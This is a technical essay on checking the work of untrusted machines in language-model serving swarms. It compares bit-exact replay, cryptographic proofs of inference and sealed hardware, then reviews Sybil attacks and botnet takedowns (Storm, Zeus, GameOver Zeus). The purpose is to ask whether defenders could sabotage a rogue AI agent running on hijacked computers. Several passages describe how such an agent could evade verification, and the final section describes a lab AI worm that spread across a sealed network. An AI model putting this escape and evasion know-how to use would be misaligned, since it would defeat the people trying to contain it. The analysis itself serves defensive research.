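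Errors within the tolerance can still do harm. Shi and colleagues' November 2026 attack disabled a model with corruption no larger than the rounding differences between honest nodes. They also tested four existing checks and found that, in 10 of 12 combinations of model and check, the check never identified the faulty node. A verifier with a tolerance tight enough to reject this corruption would also reject honest nodes.

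### Removing the tolerance

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) combines a dispute procedure with bit-identical arithmetic, which needs no tolerance. Most of the researchers work at Gensyn, a company that builds a network for machine learning on other people's computers.

In Verde, the client gives the same job to at least two providers. If the outputs differ, the providers send hashes of their intermediate results to a referee, who finds the first operator where the hashes differ. All the earlier hashes match, so the providers agree on that operator's input. The referee recomputes that operator to see which provider was wrong. This takes roughly a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model, so the client can usually be the referee.

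The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest. With three nodes per stage and 10% of nodes hostile, requiring only one honest node per stage, rather than an honest majority, would lower the chance that hostile nodes capture at least one stage of a 22-stage chain from 46% to 2.2%. But if all the providers for a job return the same wrong result, no dispute arises and the client accepts it.

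RepOps, Gensyn's library for fixing the order of additions, slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30%. A Llama model with a billion weights took about 60% longer to run with RepOps on an A100. Since at least two providers do each job, a job takes at least about 3.2 times the computation of one ordinary run. RepOps runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which excludes the AMD and Apple machines that some swarms accept.

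*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) achieves a much lower overhead by requiring every node and verifier for a request to use the same GPU model, driver and software versions. The node signs hashes of the request and the answer, and stores an encrypted copy of both. During a challenge period, verifiers can rerun the request and compare the two answers byte by byte.

Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines, 10,000 runs in all, and every hash matched. Changing the batch size by 20% made no difference. The added latency was 1.8%. No results matched between an A100 and an H100, although the token scores differed by only about one part in ten million. The researchers also traced some mismatches to faulty memory and now require error-correcting memory, which many consumer GPUs lack. Without it, an honest owner could lose a deposit because of a single flipped bit.

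One honest verifier can detect fraud in EigenAI, but it can't punish the node by itself. A committee votes on each formal challenge, with members' votes weighted by their deposits, and the result stands if at least two thirds of the weighted vote supports it. The design assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the deposited money. Bit-exact computation makes the evidence unambiguous, but a dishonest committee can still ignore it.

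### Which machines can agree exactly

Splitting a model by layers doesn't prevent exact agreement. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when a model was spread over one, two and four A100s. This makes sense because passing an activation to another machine only copies it. Unmodified software also gave identical bits in repeated runs, as long as the GPU model, the software versions, the compression format and the number of GPUs sharing each layer stayed the same.

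Batch size usually still affected the results in those tests, so a verifier would need to know how many other requests the node was handling at the time and reproduce that. Kernels that give the same result for any batch size avoid the problem but run more slowly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that throughput fell by about 61.5% in Thinking Machines' first version and about 34% in SGLang, a widely used serving program. EigenAI's 1.8% figure comes from different software and small batches, so it isn't directly comparable.

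Exact comparison can also conflict with the fast prefill check. Prefill and decode may use different kernels, which may round differently even on the same GPU. Repeating the decode exactly would avoid this but lose most of the speed advantage. *Vosti* (2026) describes serving software designed to give each token the same numbers in prefill and decode, which should let a verifier use prefill and still require identical bits. The software's guarantee holds only for a fixed deployment, not for arbitrary hardware.

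In *LLM-42* (2026), the server instead generates text with its normal fast kernels, then replays the tokens in batches of a fixed shape and discards any that differ before the user sees them. The fixed shape makes the final text reproducible. A verifier could repeat the replay, but it would still need hardware that rounds the same way.

The hardware restriction may ease. The matrix kernels by Cooper and colleagues gave matching results across three generations of Nvidia GPUs, for both prefill-sized and decode-sized inputs. If someone extends this to attention and the other operations, owners of different Nvidia cards could check each other exactly. Until then, a mixed swarm could pair nodes with the same GPU, as BOINC does with similar computers, and use a tolerance for nodes without a match. Such pairing makes collusion easier, however.

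A rogue agent could use the same methods, and it could act more easily than a paying client once it knew which node was wrong. It needs no deposits or committee, because it can stop sending work to a node that fails a check. It could also be its own referee if it had one trusted computer. But hijacked machines are likely to be a mixture of types, and wherever the agent can't find two that match, it would have to tolerate small differences between their outputs, so corruption within that tolerance would go undetected.

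## Cryptographic proofs and sealed hardware

Dishonest verifiers in VeriLLM can outvote an honest one, which then needs a cryptographic proof to overturn the wrong result. If every node supplied such a proof with its answer, voting would be unnecessary. Sealed hardware could achieve something similar by stopping a machine's owner from changing the program that runs on it.

### What a proof of inference establishes

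A proof of inference shows that an answer y satisfies

y = F(W, x, r),

where F is the model's exact computation, W its weights, x the prompt and r a random seed that the node didn't choose. The publisher of the model first commits to W. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a proof system for models of practical size and points out that anyone can check such a proof later without having the weights. The check relies on cryptographic assumptions and doesn't require any other node to be honest.

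A Sable proof covers every generated token, the random choices, and the point where the text stops, so it would catch the node in the earlier TopLoc example, which answered "no" regardless of the contract's contents and then computed genuine activations for that answer.

### Why proofs are expensive

The prover has to express the whole computation as equations between integers, with arithmetic modulo a prime. Even rounding becomes an equation. To divide a sum A by 2^k and round to the nearest whole number c, the prover supplies c and a remainder u such that

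A + 2^(k−1) = 2^k · c + u, with 0 ≤ u < 2^k.

For A = 45 and k = 3, this is 49 = 8 · 6 + 1, so the result is 6. Modulo a small prime such as 37, however, 49 equals 12, and 12 = 8 · 1 + 4, so a cheating prover could claim the result is 1. Sable prevents this by limiting the size of every quantity so that both sides of each equation stay below its prime, which is about 2.1 billion.

The verifier doesn't check the equations one by one. Suppose e_1, …, e_n are the errors in n equations, all zero if the work is correct. After the prover has committed to its numbers, the verifier picks a random r, and the prover has to show that

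e_1 + e_2·r + … + e_n·r^(n−1) = 0.

If any error isn't zero, at most n − 1 values of r satisfy this. With a trillion equations and 2^124 possible values of r, a wrong computation passes less than once in 10^25 tries. Sable's protocol has more steps but works on the same principle. A proof can therefore catch one wrong number in one answer, which spot checks usually miss.

The computation needed for a proof depends on the number of equations and the amount of data behind them. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, Solberg's prover commits to about 600 billion numbers and looks up 700 billion values in tables. The tables replace operations that are awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials.

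The node also has to serve an integer version of the model, because floating-point results depend on the order of additions. Integer arithmetic gives the same result on any correctly programmed machine, so the verifier doesn't have to allow for numerical differences in a swarm of mixed hardware. Converting the model to integers makes it slightly worse. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same next token highest as the original did at 86.3% of positions. On two newer models, scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

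### From zkLLM to late 2026

zkLLM, a system from 2024, took up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, give this as the cost of a single token. Ong and colleagues estimated that the proofs available in early 2025 would need about 23 days for a reply of 2,000 tokens. Both figures look too pessimistic, because a prover can process a finished text in one pass. Solberg reports that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per weight and token, which only works out if zkLLM's 15 minutes covered roughly 2,000 tokens.

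Anthropic released a second system, FlashProve, in November 2026. Its proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement being proved. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly swaps in a cheaper model. The table uses Solberg's comparison of the two systems, with FlashProve's overhead from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

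| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion) |
| Text length | Up to 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving time compared with inference | 41–50 times | 70–95 times |
| Proof size | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB |
| Tokens checked by default | The whole reply | One |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

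The overheads differ less than they appear to, because Solberg compares proving with his own integer server. Against a faster 8-bit server, Sable's overhead factor is about 90. Sable takes 92.5 seconds and about 6 cents of GPU time to prove 4,096 tokens, and checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one CPU core.

FlashProve's default proof shows only that one token is the model's most likely continuation of a text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and the proof still passes if a node cuts a reply short. Sable's statement is therefore more useful to a client worried about hostile nodes. Hiding the weights doesn't matter if the model is public.

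### Cheaper methods that check less

Several methods from 2026 avoid most of this cost by checking only part of the computation, or by relying on a second server.

In TensorCommitments, by Baser and colleagues, the node commits to the activations of all layers, and the verifier asks it to open selected ones. With Llama 2, this adds 0.97% to inference time for the node and 0.12% for the verifier, which needs no GPU. The cryptography guarantees only that the opened values match the commitment, so the chance of catching a wrong answer depends on which layers the verifier opens. The verifier favours layers that a scoring rule ranks as critical, but a hostile node with the same public weights could presumably compute the scores and corrupt a low-ranked layer. The method also needs a trusted party to generate its public parameters without revealing the secret used to create them.

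In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) check random paths through the model. The verifier starts at one number in the output, recomputes it from the activations and weights that feed into it, picks one of those activations at random, and repeats the process until it reaches the input. They chose paths over isolated numbers because a substituted model tends to differ visibly only in the later layers. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes, and the verifier reads only the activations and weights along the path.

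Their formal guarantee covers a node that runs a substantially different model. They also tried to forge traces by several other methods, and none passed. A small change is harder to catch. If a node alters one of 4,096 activations in a layer and computes everything after it correctly, a path that is equally likely to pick any activation in that layer has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting the altered one. With 1,000 paths, the change would be found only 22% of the time.

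*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a method that uses two servers. The client can verify the result with information published by the model's owner, and neither server learns the prompt. The servers have no overhead beyond ordinary inference. For Llama 2 70B, the client needs 179 MB of storage, compared with 140 GB to run the model itself. The method assumes that the two servers don't collude, but in an open swarm one person may own both.

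*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, lets the node run its usual floating-point software. After the reply, the node commits to a record of the computation and proves that randomly chosen parts of it are correct to within rounding error. The proof also covers some conditions in full, such as the committed hidden prompt and the link to earlier turns in a conversation. By default, the node proves 315 samples, with 105 each from processing the input, generating the reply, and choosing tokens.

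### How sampled checks add up over repeated requests

Suppose a computation has 1,000 blocks and the verifier opens five random ones per reply. If a node saves money by computing a fifth of the blocks badly, it passes the check on one reply with probability 0.8^5, or 33%, and on ten replies in a row with probability 0.8^50, or about 0.0014%. Anchuri and colleagues rely on repeated checks to catch cheating in this way, and they recommend their method for audits and for providers who would lose money if caught.

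As with spot checks of whole outputs, repeating the check across many replies doesn't help catch a hostile node that corrupts only one block in one reply. The node has a 99.5% chance of passing the check on that reply.

FlashProve-Next needs many more than five samples because no verifier picks them live. Instead, the node derives the random choices from a hash of its own commitments and the reply, so anyone can check the proof later. But a cheating node can change a detail and try again until the choices miss its errors. If half of the work is bad, k samples miss it with probability 0.5^k. Song allows for 2^64 attempts, so with 105 samples the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most about

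2^64 · 2^(−105) = 2^(−41).

That is less than one in two trillion, but only if at least half of the work in a category is bad. Song acknowledges that a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without violating the guarantee. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples and makes the proof about 6.6 times as expensive. If a hostile node changes one word in a 500-token answer, 105 samples of the token choices include that word only 19% of the time. Song says the system doesn't try to prevent such small tampering.

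FlashProve-Next is also still slow. On a 16 GB consumer GPU, the full set of samples took 3,878 seconds for a 152-token text and a model with only 0.6 billion weights. The proof was 150 MB, and a CPU checked it in 12 seconds. Sable was over a thousand times faster per token, on a model about 50 times larger. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Sable ran on a much more powerful GPU and doesn't hide the weights. FlashProve-Next also needs no more samples for longer texts. A newer version with 153 samples took 450 seconds on an 84 GB GPU, but it depends on an external source of randomness.

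### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated region of a chip. The hardware blocks access to the enclave's memory, even by the computer's operating system, and switches off debugging tools that could reveal or change what the program inside does (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, *Confidential Inference Systems*, 2025).

The client also needs evidence that the right program is inside the enclave. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the start-up code, the operating system and the program. It then produces a signed statement of these hashes, called an attestation, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The client checks the signature, compares the hashes with those of the published program, and sends its prompt encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.

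With an enclave, the node can run the ordinary floating-point model, and nobody has to repeat the work to check it. In a swarm that splits the model's layers across nodes, each enclave would also have to encrypt and sign its activations before they leave the chip. Otherwise the node's owner could alter them on the way to the next node.

Running a large model this way requires support in the GPU as well as the CPU. Nvidia's H100 can decrypt data inside the chip, keep it in protected memory and produce its own attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attaching a GPU without these features to a CPU enclave. Song writes that GPU attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Google already uses a TPU enclave in production. Support is therefore spreading among data-centre chips, but consumer graphics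 cards generally lack it. Intel has left SGX, its older enclave technology, out of consumer processors since 2021.

With attestation, the client trusts the chip's manufacturer instead of the node's owner. Anyone who obtains a valid signing key can forge attestations for programs that never ran. In 2018, researchers extracted such keys from Intel's SGX with Foreshadow, a side-channel attack that exploited traces left by instructions the processor had run ahead of time. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from effects of a computation, such as its timing. Manufacturers can often fix these flaws with updates.

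Physical attacks are a more serious problem for swarms. In October 2025, TEE.fail demonstrated an attack using a device that costs under $1,000 and sits between a server's processor and its memory. The attack extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems and used them to undermine attestation for Nvidia GPUs too. A cloud company can keep strangers away from its servers, but in a swarm the possible attacker owns the machine and has physical access to it.

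AFTune, a system by Jin and colleagues, avoids the need for a GPU enclave. An ordinary GPU runs the model and records the activations between groups of layers. A CPU enclave later recomputes a random selection of these groups, loading only one at a time. The comparison must allow for rounding differences. The sampling is as weak against a single corrupted reply as in the example above. If the weights are public, a client with a trusted computer could do these checks without an enclave.

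### Whether a swarm of home computers could use them

For a swarm of mixed consumer machines, proofs seem more promising than sealed hardware, though not for every request. Sable needed 37 GiB of GPU memory and 101 GiB of main memory for a 4,096-token text. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top consumer card, has only 32 GB of GPU memory. Shorter texts would help with GPU memory, but splitting the model wouldn't help much, because the peak depends on a single layer. Uploading the proof for 4,096 tokens would also take about 57 seconds at 20 megabits a second.

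The proof can in principle be split into parts. *NanoZK*, a system from March 2026, produces a separate proof for each layer and links them with hashes. According to its paper, different machines can generate these proofs at the same time once the model has run, and checking all of them for a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds. In a swarm, each node could prove its own stage, and an invalid proof would identify the node that sent it. Nobody seems to have shown this across home computers at Sable's scale.

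I think cryptographic proofs are best used today to prove selected answers. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as inference, proving one reply in 100 raises the total computation by half. After the nodes have committed to their replies, the client could choose which ones to have proved, always including those it plans to act on. A rogue agent could do the same if its nodes had enough memory.

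Enclaves would suit a swarm of rented data-centre machines better than a swarm of home computers. Requiring enclaves would exclude most consumer hardware, and owners could still physically attack the machines that remained.

Neither technique can force a node to respond. A node can withhold its proof, and the owner of a sealed machine can unplug it. Sable also gives a node a possible excuse, because Sable's integer arithmetic is undefined when certain values leave their allowed range. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text, but someone who knows the weights could search for one. A client with the weights could check the excuse by running the integer model itself.

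## Getting nodes into a hostile network: false identities and the record against botnets

Votes, random audits and verifier committees work best when hostile nodes are a small share of the swarm. But software can only count identities, and one person can create many of them. If a swarm has H honest nodes, someone who wants a share f of all identities needs

s = f·H / (1 − f)

of their own. With 1,000 honest nodes, 111 identities make up a tenth of the swarm and 1,000 make up half, enough for colluding nodes to win a vote of three half the time. The identities formed this way are called Sybil identities. Criminals can use them against a university's swarm, and researchers and police have used them against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

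### Why a swarm can't count its members

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur argues that a computer can't reliably tell whether two strangers on a network are separate entities, because it receives only messages from them. It can check with a trusted authority, test the strangers itself, or rely on what other participants say. Without an authority, it has only the last two methods, and Douceur proves limits on both.

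A test has to require something that one machine can't do for two identities at once. The tester might send each identity a random value y and a deadline for finding x and z such that the last n bits of hash(x | y | z) are zero, where | joins the values. The only known way to find them is trial and error. Each extra bit doubles the work, while checking an answer takes one hash. The tester could also ask each identity to store a large amount of unique data, or to reply within a short time.

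Such tests measure resources, so anyone with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as ρ participants. If a swarm admits people with 8 GB graphics cards and tests only memory, the owner of a server with eight 80 GB GPUs can pass as 80 participants.

That limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise one machine can solve puzzles for any number of identities, one after another. Storage tests can continue after admission, but they use up the space that participants were supposed to contribute.

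Language model serving doesn't offer an easy substitute. Every node that holds a given stage has the same weights, so one copy can answer for any number of identities. Sending each identity a different prompt at the same time would be harder to cheat, but a GPU can process many requests together with little extra time, so a single card could probably pass as several nodes.

Relying on existing members to vouch for newcomers is weaker still. If a swarm admits anyone whom q members vouch for, q hostile members can admit as many false identities as they like. Even one ordinary machine can get about one identity accepted for every q honest members if members test newcomers at different times. It presents a new name to each group of q members and passes the groups' tests one after another. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, it ends up with about 100 identities.

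According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks. The authority must ensure that nobody gets two certificates, which in practice means manual or in-person checks, and must revoke stolen ones. Some systems depend on an authority implicitly. For example, a rule of one identity per internet address relies on the organisations that assign addresses.

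### What deposits, reputation and invitations cost an intruder

A swarm that can't rule out false identities can make them expensive by requiring a deposit for each one. At $100 per identity, controlling a tenth of the 1,000-node swarm above would tie up about $11,000, and controlling half would tie up $100,000. An operator who avoids getting caught gets the deposits back, so the cost may be little more than the interest lost. Deposits work best in large swarms, where an intruder needs more identities to reach the same share.

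A reputation system requires an intruder to spend time doing honest work before other nodes trust it. The system is weak if members rate each other, because false identities can exchange good ratings. It works better if each client keeps its own record, but a node can still behave well until the client trusts it and then cheat, as it can with adaptive checking.

To join an invitation-only network, an intruder must win over an existing member. Limiting how many people each member can invite slows the intruder down, but each false identity that gets in may get invitations of its own to hand out.

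A rich operator can meet any of these requirements more easily than a volunteer can. A government trying to enter a criminal network would therefore have an advantage over most intruders, as long as the network admitted strangers.

### How a peer finds others, and how false entries misdirect it

A network without a central server still needs a directory. Many such networks use a distributed hash table, which spreads the directory over the participants, or peers. Petals nodes announce their layers in a directory of this kind. Each peer has an ID, and each entry has a key of the same length. Peers normally store the entries whose keys are close to their IDs.

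*Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets* (Holz, Steiner and colleagues, 2008) describes a common way to measure how close two IDs are. Software compares them bit by bit, writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, and reads the result as a binary number. The distance between 1011 and 0111, for example, is 1100, or 12.

Suppose a peer is looking for key 0110 and has the addresses of two others, 0001 at distance 7 and 1110 at distance 8. It queries the nearer one, which returns the address of 0100, at distance 2. That peer has the address of 0111, at distance 1. No peer has the address of a closer one, so the search ends and 0111 supplies the entry. Real IDs are much longer (128 bits in the network that Holz and colleagues studied), but a search needs few steps even in a large network because each step brings it closer to the key.

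Any peer on the route can misdirect the search. If 0001 is a false identity, its operator can send the search to another false identity with the ID 0110, at distance zero from the key. The search then ends at a machine that can return any entry or none. In an eclipse attack, false identities surround a key or fill a peer's contact list so completely that every search ends with them.

Someone who eclipsed a serving swarm's directory entries for one stage could send a client only to hostile nodes for that stage, even if very few of the swarm's nodes were hostile.

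### Entering a network that picks its own machines

Anyone can join Petals by installing the software, but a botnet's operators recruit computers by breaking into them. A defender who wants a machine in the botnet therefore has to set up one that the operators will choose to break into. Security researchers call such a machine a honeypot.

To get a working copy of the program behind Storm, a botnet that spread by email from the end of 2006, Holz and colleagues kept email addresses whose only purpose was to attract spam. They used eight versions of three web browsers to open the links they received, because Storm's websites attacked only browsers that reported a vulnerable version. A successful attack gave the researchers the program.

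The researchers needed only one infected machine. The copy of the program on it contained the addresses of other infected machines, and its traffic showed how they communicated. The researchers could then write their own client and join as often as they wanted, because the other machines could not tell an infected computer from a program that sent the same messages. A network that hijacks its members is effectively open to anyone with a copy of its program, unless the operators give each hijacked machine its own credentials.

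A rogue agent could do that, since it would know which machines it had broken into. Defenders would then need a separate bait machine for every node they wanted in the swarm. Each bait machine would also need a graphics card good enough for the agent to want to use it, whereas a spam botnet can use almost any home computer.

### Storm: orders that anyone could overwrite

Machines infected with Storm found a control server through a distributed hash table, and the operators never contacted them directly. Each machine computed a key from the date and a random number from 0 to 31, then looked up that key in the table. The operators knew the 32 possible keys for each day and published there the information that led the machines to a control server. At first they used OVERNET, which ordinary file-sharers also used, and in October 2007 they began to move to a separate network for infected machines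 only.

Nobody had to sign an entry, so anyone who knew the keys could publish under them. Holz and colleagues got the keys by repeatedly running a captured copy of the bot on an isolated machine. Setting the machine's clock forward let them collect keys before the bots began using them.

The team first watched the network by adding 2^24 false identities, about 17 million. A single computer could run thousands of these because they didn't need to store anything about the peers they answered. From December 2007 to early February 2008, between 5,000 and 40,000 infected machines were online in Storm's own network at any one time. Before counting the bots, the team had to filter out what looked like other researchers' experiments in San Diego, Atlanta and elsewhere.

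An attempt to eclipse a key in Storm's network failed. The method had worked on a similar file-sharing network, but Storm's stored each entry on twenty peers that weren't necessarily the closest to the key, so some copies always lay outside the area the false identities covered.

The researchers then flooded a key with their own entries. About every five seconds, they tried to publish them to about 2,200 peers, and about 400 accepted. A normal search stops when it has enough results, so a bot would find the fake entries and stop before reaching a real one. Within minutes, Storm's entries had nearly disappeared from normal searches for that key. They came back after the flooding stopped, and a search that asked every peer could find them even during the flooding.

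So the attack suppressed Storm's orders only while somebody kept it running, and a change to the search program would have defeated it. Holz and colleagues concluded that flooding all the keys would disrupt the botnet's communication, but the published test covered only one key. Storm's bots published under roughly 1,000 keys a day in OVERNET because many versions of the program were in circulation. Davis, Fernandez and colleagues (2008) examined a related approach in *Sybil attacks as a mitigation strategy against the Storm botnet*.

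Storm eventually became inactive, but researchers believe its operators moved on to other botnets. Waledac, Storm's presumed successor, appeared in December 2008, and Kelihos, Waledac's presumed successor, appeared in late 2010.

### What made some later botnets harder to enter

By 2012 the active botnets had dropped distributed hash tables. Each infected machine kept a list of some other members, called a peer list, and passed on whatever news it received. Orders no longer had a fixed storage place, so surrounding a key achieved nothing. Researchers turned to sinkholing, which replaces the entries in every machine's peer list with the addresses of servers the defenders control.

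Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013), in *SoK*, compared the four families still active in November 2012. They studied the programs' code, built trial attacks and tested them on the live networks, without trying to take any network down. The sizes in the table count the internet addresses seen in 24 hours. They overstate the number of computers when a computer's address changes during the day, and understate it when several computers share an address.

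| Botnet | Size | How a false address gets in | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos v3 | 15,000 | Bots prefer recent entries and accept a whole new list at once | Backup internet domains, used only if no peer responds |
| ZeroAccess v2 | 1.4 million in four networks | Bots accept lists they didn't ask for and keep the newest entries | New entries overwrite old ones within seconds |
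| Zeus | 193,000 | Bots add anyone who contacts them, if they know fewer than 50 peers | Automatic blocking of busy addresses, and backup domains |
| Sality v3 | 912,000 | Bots add peers that announce themselves | Bots won't replace a peer that has a good record |

Kelihos looks small partly because the researchers could only crawl it, asking each machine for its peer list and then contacting the machines on it. Crawling misses most computers behind home routers, because they can connect to other machines but can't accept unsolicited connections. For the other three networks, the researchers also inserted their own machines and waited for infected computers to contact them. In Sality, this method found about 41 times as many addresses as crawling did.

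Defenders sinkholed two versions of Kelihos, in September 2011 and March 2012. The operators then released a third with much the same design, and Rossow and colleagues judged that the same attack would work again. They expected sinkholing to succeed against ZeroAccess over time, but to work only briefly against Zeus unless someone also took over the backup domains.

Sality was the hardest botnet to attack because its machines scored their neighbours. A machine's score rose when it answered correctly and fell when it answered wrongly, and only machines with good scores were recommended to others. The researchers could get in by following the rules exactly, which earned them high scores. They had much more trouble removing existing members. They found a way to corrupt the entry for a high-scoring machine, but it didn't work on machines behind home routers.

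A botnet's lifespan depended on more than its defences. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived of these families even though it was one of the easier ones to sinkhole, presumably because nobody with enough resources had tried.

All four families signed their orders, which was their biggest improvement over Storm. Each infected machine carried the operators' public key and ignored any order without a matching signature, so defenders could no longer tell the machines to stop sending spam or delete the malicious program. Zeus's signed orders had nothing to mark them as new, so it was possible to resend an old one.

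Botnet operators also looked for intruders. *Reliable Recon in Adversarial Peer-to-Peer Botnets* (Andriesse, Rossow and Bos, 2015) reports that every major peer-to-peer botnet except Storm limited how many identities could share an internet address. Zeus allowed each peer list only one entry from any block of 4,096 neighbouring addresses. Such limits make false identities harder to add in large numbers, much as requiring a deposit does, because an intruder needs addresses from many different networks.

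The same paper shows that the defenders hid badly. Andriesse and colleagues placed 512 machines in Zeus and 64 in Sality, and looked for members that didn't behave like infected computers. They found 21 crawlers and 10 passive listening posts in Zeus, and 11 crawlers in Sality, belonging to well-known security companies, research laboratories and emergency response teams. All made mistakes that gave them away, such as always using the same value in a field that should be random. Even without these mistakes, the crawlers would have stood out because they contacted far more members than an ordinary machine does.

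### GameOver Zeus: cutting every channel at once

GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, stole bank passwords. In 2014 the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* put its size at 500,000 to 1 million computers and its victims' losses at more than $100 million. Earlier attempts to sinkhole the botnet had failed, and its operators had responded by flooding the defenders' servers with traffic.

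The weakness, listed in the table above, was that a bot would accept changes to its peer list from any machine, even though the operators signed program updates and configuration files. Defenders could therefore replace a bot's ten or so real contacts with a couple of their own servers.

That wasn't enough by itself, as three people involved in the operation explained the following year (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, in *Gameover Zeus*). Infected machines sent stolen data and received commands through a separate layer of relays. Each machine kept a list of up to 20 relays and switched only when its current one stopped responding. The defenders could poison this list too, but they needed internet providers to cut off the working relays so that the machines would switch.

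The botnet also had backup domains. If a machine lost contact with its peers, it tried domain names that the program generated by a formula, 1,000 of them each week. The team reproduced the formula, worked out the names in advance, and had them directed to its own server, which sent out a poisoned peer list. Some domain registries cooperated voluntarily, and others required a court order. Russian domains were outside the court's jurisdiction, so internet providers in the United States had to block connections to them.

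The operation began on 30 May 2014 and involved police from more than ten countries. CrowdStrike, a security company that took part, says it also had to take the operators' servers offline at the same time, so that they couldn't regain control in the first few hours.

The disruption worked. In July, the U.S. Department of Justice told a court that all or nearly all of the active infected machines were communicating only with the substitute server (*Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*). Cleaning the machines took longer. The number of infected systems fell 31%, from 200,407 in June to 137,863 on 7 July (CRN, *DOJ*). CrowdStrike counted more than 2 million quarantined machines, presumably because it included every machine seen up to then rather than only those active at one time.

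The old network never came back, but the criminals partly recovered. On 10 July, six weeks after the operation began, spam was spreading a new version of the program. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus Re-emerges Without Peer-to-Peer Capability* reports that this version relied on central servers and a new formula for generating domain names, and that the defenders still controlled the old peer-to-peer network. By the end of the month, the new version had infected almost 10,000 devices, according to Softpedia's *Gameover Zeus Botnet May See a Second Take Down*. That was a small fraction of the original botnet's size.

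### Decoy songs

The record industry tried something closer to corrupting results. In the early 2000s it paid companies such as Overpeer to put damaged copies of new songs into KaZaA, a file-sharing network with more than 3 million active users on a typical day. The decoys carried the right title and artist, but many had tens of seconds of noise in the middle, and others were cut short or contained a different song.

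Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2005), in *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems*, searched most of KaZaA for seven songs. For many popular recent songs, more than half of the copies were polluted, while older songs were hardly affected. Estimates of the polluted share for popular titles in spring 2004 ranged from 50 to 80%.

The companies didn't have to supply all those copies themselves, because people downloaded decoys into their shared folders, where others downloaded them in turn. KaZaA let users rate files, but Liang and colleagues found that the ratings were no use for spotting decoys.

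Even so, pollution on this scale mostly wasted people's time. If 80% of copies are bad, a user who picks at random needs five downloads on average to get a good one, or two if half are bad. A listener recognises noise at once and can delete the file. Liang and colleagues didn't measure how many people gave up, but they describe file-sharing as still rampant after decoys became common.

### Why corrupting a computation is a different task

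These operations corrupted addresses, orders or files, none of which required the intruder to do the network's real work. So one computer could run thousands of false identities inside Storm, and a sinkhole only has to answer a few kinds of message. But a node in a language model swarm has to hold a stage of the model and compute it quickly enough that the client keeps using it. Defenders who wanted 100 nodes in a rogue swarm would need enough hardware for all 100 to do this, unless they only corrupted the swarm's directory.

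Of the methods used against botnets, corrupting the directory applies most directly here. A swarm's client needs some way to find nodes, and false directory entries could isolate it or steer it towards machines the defenders chose. An agent that kept a private list of its nodes and never accepted additions from strangers would be much less vulnerable to this, but it would have trouble replacing nodes that disappeared.

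Signatures protect a serving swarm less well than a botnet. A botnet's operators know what order they want to give, so they can sign it before sending it, and any machine can check the signature. A rogue agent can sign its instructions to its nodes in the same way, which would stop defenders from issuing false ones. But the client of a serving swarm doesn't know the right activation in advance, or it wouldn't need the node, and the node's signature on its reply is just as valid when the activation is wrong.

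KaZaA had the same gap. Its software identified each version of a song by a hash of the file's contents, so users could be sure they got the version they requested, even if it was a decoy. They could detect a decoy by listening to it, but there is no such easy test for an activation.

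## Could defenders sabotage a rogue agent's network from inside?

Defenders who entered botnets corrupted addresses and orders. Corrupting the computation that a rogue agent runs on would be new, and there seems to be no published experiment in which anyone tried it. The case for trying rests on five premises:

1. The agent depends on machines it can't trust.
2. Defenders can supply enough of those machines.
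3. The agent doesn't notice the corruption, or catching it costs more than the machines are worth.
4. The agent can't retreat to machines it does trust.
5. Sabotage hurts the agent more than removing its machines would.

If any of them fails, the plan fails or loses most of its value. Two laboratory studies from 2026 show how much such an agent might depend on other machines. For most of the rest, we have to rely on arithmetic because we lack evidence.

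### A laboratory worm that borrowed its answers

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing yet to a rogue swarm. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and this one used an open language model to plan each step. The researchers released it in a sealed virtual network of 33 machines, each with at least one planted weakness and no active defences. Five of the machines counted as having GPUs. The worm was designed to install the model on any GPU machine it captured, and copies on weaker machines sent their queries to machines that had the model.

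The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each. It spread to 20.4 of the 33 machines on average, and took about five days to reach half the network.

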